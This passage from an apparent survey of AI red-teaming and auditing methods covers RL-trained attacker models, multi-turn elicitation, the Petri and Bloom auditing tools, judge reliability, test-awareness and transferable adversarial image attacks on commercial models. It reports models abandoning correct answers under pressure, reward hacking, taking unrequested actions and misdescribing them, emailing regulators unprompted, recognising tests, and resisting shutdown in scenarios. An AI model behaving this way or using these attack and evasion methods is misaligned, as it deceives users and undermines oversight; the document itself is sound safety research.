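Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B, a small chat model. They generated 25 prompts for each description and counted the best result. For hallucinations, they used 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. The model supported the claim in 85.2 per cent of cases, and in 93 per cent when the tool used 75 prompts across three rounds. For aberrant behaviour, they used 3,804 descriptions from a psychiatric manual, and the model's answers matched 80.7 per cent of them. With supervised training alone, the tool had reached 81.7 per cent for hallucinations and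 75.5 per cent for aberrant behaviour, so the later stages added only 3.5 and 5.2 percentage points.

The target model was also the judge in these two tests, so the judge may have shared the target's misconceptions. Some successes are also debatable. To make the target claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten. The target replied with details about an enzyme in the vampire's saliva. The reply may reflect a false belief, or the target may have been continuing the story.

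### Getting more than one finding

A tester who wants to repair a model needs to find many different failures, but an investigator rewarded only for success repeats itself. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) addresses this by splitting the work into two parts.

First, a language model generates many goals. Each consists of an instruction, such as persuading the user to exercise daily, and a criterion, such as whether the answer urges daily exercise. The goals only have to be varied, which is easy for a language model. Then reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, trains an attacker to meet them. The attacker starts from a model without safety training, since it might otherwise refuse. Its reward is a product:

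R = R_success × R_example × R_style × R_length

R_success is the probability that a judge answers yes to the criterion. R_example keeps the first attempt close to a sample attack for that goal. R_style is higher the less each later attempt resembles earlier ones. R_length penalises long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise make its attempts look different by adding random text. Multiplying the terms discourages the attacker from neglecting any of them. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 multiply to 0.09, while two scores of 0.5, which have the same sum, multiply to 0.25.

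To compute R_style, the program first removes the part of each prompt's embedding that reflects the goal. Two prompts that both ask for a satirical article then count as similar even if the articles are about different crimes.

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo with 654 goals involving unsafe answers. In the table, higher diversity means the prompts' embeddings differ more. An attack succeeds if OpenAI's moderation classifier flags the target's answer.

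| Training of the attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Success plus novelty (earlier method) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, rewarded for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

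The classifier doesn't check whether the answer met the goal. When Beutel and colleagues instead scored the attacks by the criteria for their goals, the success rate was 15 per cent for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3 per cent for those trained on several. R_success in this experiment was the average of the criterion score and the classifier's score, and the attackers had mostly learned to score well on the classifier without pursuing their goals. The goals therefore contributed less to the variety than one would expect from the design.

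The method followed its goals more closely for indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the target reads, such as a web page. No general classifier can recognise these, so the criterion was the only measure of success. Training raised the success rate from 2 per cent to between 32 and 42 per cent.

Measured diversity can also mislead. The attacks from the earlier novelty method looked fairly uniform to the researchers despite their higher score.

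### Conversations of several turns

Some failures appear only after a user has pushed back or mentioned something several messages earlier. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to find such failures, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Its three tasks test whether the model abandons a correct answer under pressure, forgets a preference the user stated, or produces a given harmful text.

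The simplest method reuses conversations from published benchmarks. Another prompts a small language model to write the user's messages. A third trains that model backwards on 140,000 ordinary conversations, as in Li and colleagues' first stage. The last two use reinforcement learning against the target, and differ in whether the investigator writes one message or two. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the five targets.

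| Method | Abandons a correct answer | Forgets a preference | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 4.4 | 25.0 | – |
| Prompted model | 1.9 | 7.7 | 3.8 |
| Trained on ordinary conversations | 10.4 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one message | 41.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, two messages | 38.7 | 19.3 | 35.0 |

Reinforcement learning needed a few thousand queries to the target per task, while training on ordinary conversations needed 10 to 100 times as much data. Huang and colleagues report average success rates of 45, 19 and 77 per cent, which match the results of the better of the two reinforcement-learning versions for each target.

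The search did much better than fixed tests on the first task. Four of the five targets now pass almost all of the benchmark, which dates from February 2024, but the search still made them abandon correct answers. In one conversation, Qwen3-8B correctly named the winner of a tennis final and kept its answer after the first complaint. After a second complaint, it apologised, accepted the wrong name and invented a score.

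On forgotten preferences, however, the fixed tests did better on average. They found more failures on the three smallest targets and fewer on the other two. This task had only 20 conversations, so each one counts for 5 percentage points.

The search again tended to settle on one pattern. On the first task, a single type of accusation accounted for a success rate of 51.6 per cent. Training separate investigators on different examples produced other patterns, though some rarely worked.

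A message can also be useful only because of what it makes possible later in the conversation. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *There are Levels to It*, train one model to choose an approach for each turn, such as a persona, and another to write the message. The reward for each turn is the harm score of the target's answer minus that of the investigator's message, plus an estimate of future rewards. Before that estimate is added, an answer that scores 0.9 gives a reward of 0.7 if the message was innocuous and scored 0.2, but only 0.1 if the message scored 0.8.

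### Petri and Bloom

These investigators need training for each task. Auditing tools instead prompt a capable general-purpose model to write the test inputs. One such tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. The tester describes a situation in plain language, and an auditor model creates everything the target sees, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of any software tools the target calls. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

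In a first trial on 14 target models with 111 situations, several models told outsiders about apparent wrongdoing at a fictional company without being asked. They did so more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were involved. Some also reported harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that the models were partly following the pattern of a familiar story.

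Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 situations, two auditors and three judges. Grok 4 stood out because it often took actions nobody had requested and then described them inaccurately when asked. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the UK AI Security Institute.

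Unlike Petri, which is exploratory, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. In four stages, a language model studies the behaviour, invents situations, acts them out with the target and scores the results from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The paper tests 16 models for four behaviours, one of which is a model's tendency to favour itself when choosing between options. Claude Sonnet 4 did this less when it could reason for longer, mostly because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge.

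Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom detects real differences by giving a model ten odd traits, one at a time, through hidden instructions. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. *AuditBench* (2026) is a larger test of this kind, with 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. In this test, investigator agents succeeded most often with tools that only query the target. Some other tools produced accurate hypotheses that the agents then failed to use.

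The results also depend on which model does the auditing. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to look for reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating. With Grok 4.5 as the target, the average score was 1.7 out of 10 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 audited itself. Giving the GPT-5.6 auditor records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark raised its score to 6.1. Most of that increase came from the benchmark's one-paragraph summary, which the researchers had included with the records, and it disappeared when they described the same behaviour differently. A low score may therefore mean only that the auditor didn't test the right situation.

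### How often the judge is wrong

Researchers usually check a judge against human labels. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 judges with them. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. The team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised their correlations. GPT-5 often scored the same transcript differently on repeated runs.

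Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, labelled 65 Petri transcripts for signs that the target model suspected it was being tested. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched their labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all qualities at once. Slater and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, which agreed moderately with one another, but collected no human labels.

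Judges that agree on most responses may still disagree about the successful attacks. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses to prompts made with GCG, the gradient method. People counted 48 responses as successful attacks. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the other 112. The reported success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the judge and the target.

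A nearly correct total can also include many errors. OpenAI's moderation classifier counted 58 successes when there were actually 48, and only 13 of those it counted were right. The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff. With one judge that scored from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

High agreement between judges can also be misleading when nearly all the answers fall into one category. If two judges each randomly label 95 per cent of answers as failures, they will agree about 90 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about zero. *AdversaBench* (2026) reports high raw agreement but a kappa near zero for judges that confirm failures.

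A search makes a judge's errors more harmful because it selects for high scores. In the comparison of eight judges, Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the unsuccessful responses. If its errors were independent, a tool that tried 25 prompts and found no real failure would still have about a 40 per cent chance of reporting a failure. Training the investigator on the judge's score can be worse, because it can teach the investigator to produce the answers that the judge gets wrong. Checking the judge on ordinary answers is not enough, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges can become less reliable on answers produced by attacks or by unfamiliar models.

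Several precautions reduce the problem. When Li and colleagues trained their investigator on harmful requests, they added a second judge to check that the answers were actually harmful, because the reward otherwise depended only on how an answer began. Beutel and colleagues saw anecdotal signs that narrow criteria are harder to exploit than general ones, but consider the problem unsolved. The most direct check is to have a person read the transcripts behind the scores, as Anthropic recommends for Petri.

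### Scenes that look like tests

When an auditor invents a company, its emails and its software, the resulting scenario may be artificial. The target may then behave differently because it recognises a test. Whether the same behaviour occurs in real use is a separate problem.

Petri 2.0 added more realistic descriptions of the situations and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages before the target sees them. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs that the target suspected a test by a median of 47.3 per cent. They also made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, and some targets missed them, so a lower score on such an audit doesn't necessarily mean that the target is better behaved.

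A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its output. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) therefore show a judge one audit transcript and one transcript of real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is how often the judge picks the audit, so 50 per cent would mean the judge can't tell them apart. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in tests of reward hacking, while the target model cheated about as often as before.

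Some situations are suspicious however well the auditor presents them. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials alone left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials to the rewritten scenario raised it to 19.3 per cent. The measure is also biased, because the judge tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests.

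Ahlqvist and colleagues use the target to make the test conversations more realistic. The auditor drafts several versions of each message, and a copy of the target criticises them and then picks the most realistic revision. This raised the realism win rate from 10 to 26 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1 to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. Longer audits with more attempts, using similar computing power, found more misbehaviour, but in less realistic conversations.

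The more realistic audits also found different failures. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets, partly because Sonnet 4.6 more often complied with harmful requests placed inside routine work. Scores fell for GPT-5.5, whose earlier scores came largely from drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, in situations the realistic audits no longer created. The audits had also drifted from their instructions, most of all for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's criticism mentioned the purpose of the test in only about 9 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8.

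Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor a real codebase lowered reward hacking, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target. The target may reward-hack less in a realistic setting, or the codebase may have kept the auditor from inventing a situation that encourages reward hacking. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

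## Which tools need what access, and which failures they miss

The choice of tool depends on the failure a tester suspects and how much of the model the developer lets them see. The table compares nine families of tools. Its figures for the work each family requires are rough because they come from individual experiments on different models and hardware.

| Tool family | Access | Data | Must the tester name the failure? | Finds | Tends to miss | Rough cost |
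|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | White-box | None, or reference photographs | No | Strong associations of a class or neuron | Weak associations, complex layouts, manipulated networks | Up to a few thousand gradient steps per picture |
| Pixel-level patches | White-box | Ordinary photographs | Wrong class | Fragility to a small region | Causes that people can describe, changes to the whole image | One search per wrong class |
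| Generator-made patches | White-box | Ordinary photographs, a trained generator | Wrong class | Mistaken associations with objects and colours | Styles, anything the generator can't draw | One search per patch, plus a person to interpret it |
| Retrieval of real images | Query-only to white-box | A large image collection | Object or pair of classes | Repeated errors on natural images | Features missing from the collection | Thousands of model runs per object or pair |
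| Trigger inversion | Mostly white-box | Clean examples | No, if the tester can try every class | Backdoors with compact, fixed triggers | Triggers spread over an image or conversation | Minutes to a day for a small language model |
| Scans for leaked text or unusual activations | Model files or activations | None, or varied prompts and a clean model | No | Backdoors in language models | Triggers that the model doesn't leak and no prompt resembles | Forward runs, sometimes training a second model |
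| Gradient-based text editing | White-box | A starting prompt | Exact text or latent | Strings and phrases with a strong effect | Triggers that have no effect until complete | About 256,000 prompts for one full GCG search |
| Language-model investigators | Query-only, or output probabilities for some training | A description, sometimes ordinary conversations | Description in words | Unwanted behaviour in conversation | Arbitrary strings, failures the judge doesn't recognise | Thousands of short queries or about a hundred long conversations |
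| Random sampling with forecasting | Output probabilities, or many repeated queries | Realistic queries | Behaviour a judge can recognise | Rare answers to ordinary queries | Anything missing from the source of the queries | 100 to 1,000 queries, some repeated hundreds of times |

None of these tools needs an example of the failure. Some don't need the tester to name the failure either, but most of those need access to the model's internals, because their search objective has to come from the model itself, for example from a neuron's activation or a fragment of memorised text. BAIT, which looks for a backdoor's planted output, is a partial exception because it needs only output probabilities.

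### How each prior hides some failures

Suppose the classifier at the recycling plant treats both newsprint on a battery and a conveyor belt in the background as evidence of paper, and a certain scatter of coloured dots also makes it answer "paper". A pixel-level patch search would probably return the dots, since its prior doesn't favour recognisable objects. A generator that can draw newsprint might reveal the newsprint weakness. The conveyor belt weakness is easier to find by visualising the "paper" output, because a patch can't replace the whole background.

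All three searches can use the same gradients, so better access would not let them find the failures they miss. Access mainly affects how quickly a search improves and what it can use as a score. The prior determines which inputs the search is likely to return. The tester can weaken a prior that is only a penalty and search again, but a strict limit, such as a fixed image collection, excludes every input outside it.

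Using several tools helps most when they miss different failures. SNAFUE, for example, starts with patches from an image generator, so it may miss the same features as the generator-based tools.

Extra evidence can also distract the person or program interpreting it. In *AuditBench*, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to identify behaviours hidden in language models, sometimes with summaries of Petri's conversations with the target. It identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. For models that withhold information from users who might harm animals, the number fell from 60 to 37 when the agent had the summaries. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up suspicions taken from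 Petri. Running the tools separately and pooling the findings afterwards might avoid some of this loss.

### Whether queries are enough for an audit

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that query-only access is insufficient for a rigorous outside audit. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and their conclusions depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the test queries can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

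Auditors can't tell from queries alone which part of a system produced an answer. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the model's answer. In the second case, a request that gets past the filter would succeed. Auditors who can fine-tune the model can check whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Users who can fine-tune the model, or someone who steals the weights, could restore a suppressed ability.

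Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This access can help auditors identify likely faults and avoid repeating work. The researchers warn that a weak audit can be worse than none if it gives the public unjustified confidence.

The main objection to deeper access is security. According to Charnock and colleagues, someone with access to a model's activations and gradients might be able to reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights. Evaluators who test safeguards learn how to bypass them, and those who work for several developers could carry trade secrets from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release.

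Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk of leaks to about the level they already accept from common practices. Auditors could run white-box methods through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, though nobody has yet worked out how to make such an interface both flexible and secure. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work on the developer's premises, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Charnock and colleagues add that tools for private computation probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large models.

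Another objection is that query-only tools may be good enough. This is separate from the argument in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that they test real behaviour. The three best tools in *AuditBench*, all query-only, had a second language model write varied prompts for the target, and raised the auditing agent's success rate from 35.5 per cent to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, and slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing.

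These results don't settle the dispute. The best query-only tools could choose the first words of the target's answer or make it continue raw text outside the chat format, and many products don't allow either. Their gains largely disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. White-box tools may do better with a more capable agent, since the one tested often failed to act on relevant evidence. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 exercise in which query-only access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

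Querying a language model is often a good way to find a failure and always a good way to confirm one. A query search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no failure exists, which is usually what an audit is supposed to establish. The case for using gradients is stronger for image models.

### What outside testers received in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, outside testers could usually only query the model, though they could sometimes read its written reasoning too. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and treats 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time for most evaluations. The testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had far less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or repeat failed tests, so they rely on tools they already have.

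Some testers received more access in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot it ran in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it query their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see private information about how the companies use and monitor AI. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could withhold information from it and leave the pilot without any public announcement. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and left.

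METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the unedited reasoning for its later evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, all through an interface. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions. It also warns that future models might learn to hide misbehaviour from monitoring, and that testers could not check this without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

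The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests with the models' cybersecurity safeguards disabled. This partly answers the objection that queries can't separate a model from its filters, but the results don't show how the public versions behave.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*) point out that AISI has no legal power to demand models, so its access depends on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor (2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security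 Institute tests*). In October, the UK's AI minister said that AISI would keep its access before release (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

None of these accounts mentions gradients or activations. With the access they describe, outsiders could use language-model investigators and random sampling, but not GCG, feature visualization or Microsoft's backdoor scanner. The developer would have to run the last three or provide an interface for them.

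### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and uses a tool that finds half of all backdoors and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a backdoor. The tool would find 50 of them and report nothing for the other 50 and the 900 clean models. So if the tool finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor is 50 in 950, or about 5.3 per cent. If the tool finds only 5 per cent of backdoors, that chance is 95 in 995, or about 9.5 per cent, which is barely lower than the tester's original estimate.

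This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(backdoor | nothing found) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

Here π is the probability, before the search, that the model has a backdoor, s is the share of backdoors the tool finds, and f is the share of clean models it wrongly flags. If the first tool flagged 20 per cent of clean models, the result would be 6.5 per cent instead of 5.3.

A second tool that finds half of all backdoors lowers the chance from 5.3 to 2.7 per cent if its misses are independent of the first tool's. If it misses exactly the same backdoors, the chance stays at 5.3 per cent.

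The tester rarely knows s, but can estimate it by planting backdoors in copies of the model and counting how many the tool finds. The estimate applies only to similar backdoors, and is probably too high if planted backdoors are easier to find than real ones.

Success can also vary greatly with how the model learned the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, the best tool identified 86.6 per cent of hidden behaviours in one group of models, while the average across tools in the hardest group was 22.2 per cent. Suppose those were detection rates for a tool without false alarms, and we began with a 10 per cent estimated chance that a model had a hidden behaviour. A search that found nothing would lower that estimate to 1.5 per cent at the higher rate and 8.0 per cent at the lower. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always submits ten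 guesses.

Random testing allows a more definite statement because it can put an upper bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on a share p of queries, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent random queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives about 3/n. If the recycling plant's chatbot answers 1,000 randomly chosen real questions correctly, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on less than 0.3 per cent of such questions. If it receives 20,000 questions a day, it could still give up to 60 wrong answers daily. The bound assumes that the judge recognises every failure and that users keep asking the same kinds of question.

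The bound doesn't apply to an optimised search. The prompts a GCG search tries are not a random sample of what users write, and most differ from an earlier prompt by one token, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Trying 256,000 of them without success therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is below about 0.001 per cent. A tester who repeats the whole search from 30 random starting points and never succeeds can conclude that another such run would succeed less than about 10 per cent of the time, but this doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

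A successful search doesn't show how often a network fails. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck.

Access to a network's internals may allow stronger evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues recommend searching directly for harmful activations rather than for the inputs that produce them. A search that can set a layer's activations freely can choose any state that an input could produce there, and many that no input could. Finding no failure in this larger space would be more reassuring, although the search could still get stuck and miss one.

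They also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model is sycophantic, adapting its answers to a user's politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal, the model probably doesn't do this. This conclusion too depends on a search that found nothing, since a better classifier might be able to tell.

### Neuron coverage

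Software engineers often judge how thoroughly they have tested a program by its code coverage, the share of its code that the tests run. This says little about a neural network, because almost any input runs nearly all the code and the behaviour depends on the weights. In 2017, Pei and others proposed neuron coverage as a substitute, along with DeepXplore, a tool that tries to increase it:

neuron coverage = neurons activated above a threshold by at least one test input / all neurons

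Suppose a network has ten neurons. If one photograph activates neurons 1, 2 and 3, and another activates 3, 4 and 5, together they activate five of the ten neurons, so coverage is 50 per cent.

DeepXplore uses gradients to change an input until several networks trained for the same task disagree about it. It also favors changes that activate neurons no earlier test activated. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input. The method can't find an error that all the networks share.

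Later research found that neuron coverage is a poor guide to how many failures a test finds. In preliminary experiments in 2019, Zenan Li and others found no strong correlation between the coverage of a set of natural inputs and how many of them the network misclassified. They suggested that coverage-based tools had found failures by searching for adversarial inputs, and that coverage contributed little. Harel-Canada and others tested this more directly in 2020 by adding a reward for coverage to existing attack methods. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, made the inputs less natural and skewed the errors towards particular classes.

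High neuron coverage can't serve as an estimate of s, the share of failures a tool would find, partly because a failure may depend on a combination of neurons. In the example, two photographs could activate all ten neurons and give 100 per cent coverage, but they would produce at most two of the 1,024 possible on/off combinations. A backdoor could depend on one of the others. Activating a neuron also doesn't show that it works correctly.

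### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of doing so. Jones and colleagues measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities can provide information about rare failures even when a sample contains none.

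Their method estimates how the most dangerous query gets worse as the number of queries grows. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For the highest scores, a result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that its logarithm follows a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The program fits a line with coefficients a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. It then extends the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment.

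In an invented example, the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 100 million (10^8) attempts, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10^4). The exponent halves from 8 to 4. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst query in 10,000 fails once in 100 attempts, the worst in 100,000 once in ten, and the worst in a million about 32 per cent of the time. A tester who asked each of 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures.

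Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

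These forecasts used the probability of a specific harmful text, which a tester with access to output probabilities can compute in a single run. With query-only access, the tester must repeat each query many times. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts, and were right 75 per cent of the time.

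Forecasts can also help testers decide how to spend their budget. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap language model that wrote many test queries with an expensive one that wrote fewer but better ones. The forecast picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for always choosing the model that did better more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 per cent of the time.

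The largest extrapolation in the study covered three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover six, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The fit also depends on only ten queries, so an unusual test set can distort it. The forecast assumes that test and real queries come from the same source, which isn't true when attackers adapt their queries to the model. It would probably also miss a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary password.

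## From one model to another

Outside testers seldom get access to a commercial model's gradients, but they can run the search on a surrogate model. This is useful only if the inputs they find also make the commercial model fail.

### Why a surrogate's weaknesses carry over

Networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. In the simplified classifier described earlier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction that increases the score raised it by about 15. Suppose a second classifier's weights are all the same size as the first's, but only 60 per cent of them have the same sign as the first's at the same position. If all the first classifier's weights are also equal in size, the altered photograph raises the second classifier's score by about 15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 3. If only half the signs matched, as expected by chance, the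 gains and losses would roughly cancel. A modest similarity can therefore be enough for transfer, though the effect is weaker than on the surrogate.

Real networks are more complicated, but researchers can measure how similar their internal features are. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, did this with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They ran two networks on the same images and compared the activations:

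CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y hold one row of activations per image, with each column shifted to average zero, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if both networks arrange the images in the same pattern, even if they have different numbers of neurons. Nie and colleagues compared CLIP with two open vision-language models and found that the late layers were often similar, but the closest matches were not always between the final layers.

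Some models also share components. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers that its language model can process, and many developers take this encoder from CLIP. Nie and colleagues attacked 24 models through CLIP and fooled LLaVA v1.6, which uses CLIP's encoder, most often (95.5 per cent of attempts). DASH's photographs also fooled two otherwise similar models with different encoders at different rates.

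The altered pixels can depict the intended concept. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) optimised random noise to match CLIP's embedding of a short sentence about a celebrity smoking. The resulting image contained a figure resembling the celebrity and legible fragments of the words. When they asked Grok 4.2 to generate a new image from it, Grok drew the celebrity smoking. Features like these should affect any model that recognises the concept.

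### Several surrogates, random views and internal features

Most of these attacks make a source photograph x₀ look to the encoder like a different picture, t. They search for the image x that maximises

Σ_f cos(f(x), f(t)), with |x_i − x₀_i| ≤ ε for every i

The sum runs over the surrogate encoders f, and ε limits the change to each colour value. With ε = 8/255, a value on the scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8. After each gradient step, the program cuts any larger change back to ε.

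Using several surrogates helps because the differences between their gradients partly cancel when averaged. Suppose each model's gradient consists of a part that all models share and an equally long part of its own, unrelated to the others. One surrogate's gradient then has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target's. Averaging four surrogates halves the length of the unshared part and raises the similarity to 0.63. More surrogates can't raise it above 0.71, because the target's gradient has an unshared part too.

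Nie and colleagues' results also show diminishing returns from adding surrogates. On six commercial models, their attack succeeded in 60 to 75 per cent of attempts with one or two CLIP surrogates, 81.4 per cent with three and 82.2 per cent with four.

Random transformations help here as they do in feature visualization. At every step, Nie and colleagues made several randomly cropped and resized views of the images and averaged the scores. Going from three views to ten raised the success rate from 71.7 to 81.4 per cent, but increased the time per image from 86 to 245 seconds. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of each surrogate, so the search uses a slightly different network each time. Without dropout, the rate fell to 71.2 per cent. The objective also penalises scores that vary between surrogates and views, which favours changes that work fairly well on all of them.

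Matching internal features can also work better than matching only the final output. In one of Nie and colleagues' comparisons, using several late layers of the image encoders raised the success rate from 60.7 to 71.2 per cent. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the layers automatically. It calculates the gradient from each layer and favours layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the final output's. It first matches a coarse version of the target picture, 56 pixels wide, then uses sharper versions in two later stages. The method transferred better than seven earlier ones to a set of 12 models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7.

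The choice of attack method affects what a failed attack means. With the same three surrogate models and the same limit on pixel changes, a 2025 method called M-Attack fooled GPT-5.4 in 29.1 per cent of attempts, while Nie and colleagues' method fooled it in 77.2 per cent. A tester who had tried only M-Attack would have greatly underestimated how easily the model could be fooled.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

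Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered images correctly. It chooses the weights θ to minimise

E_{x,y} [max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

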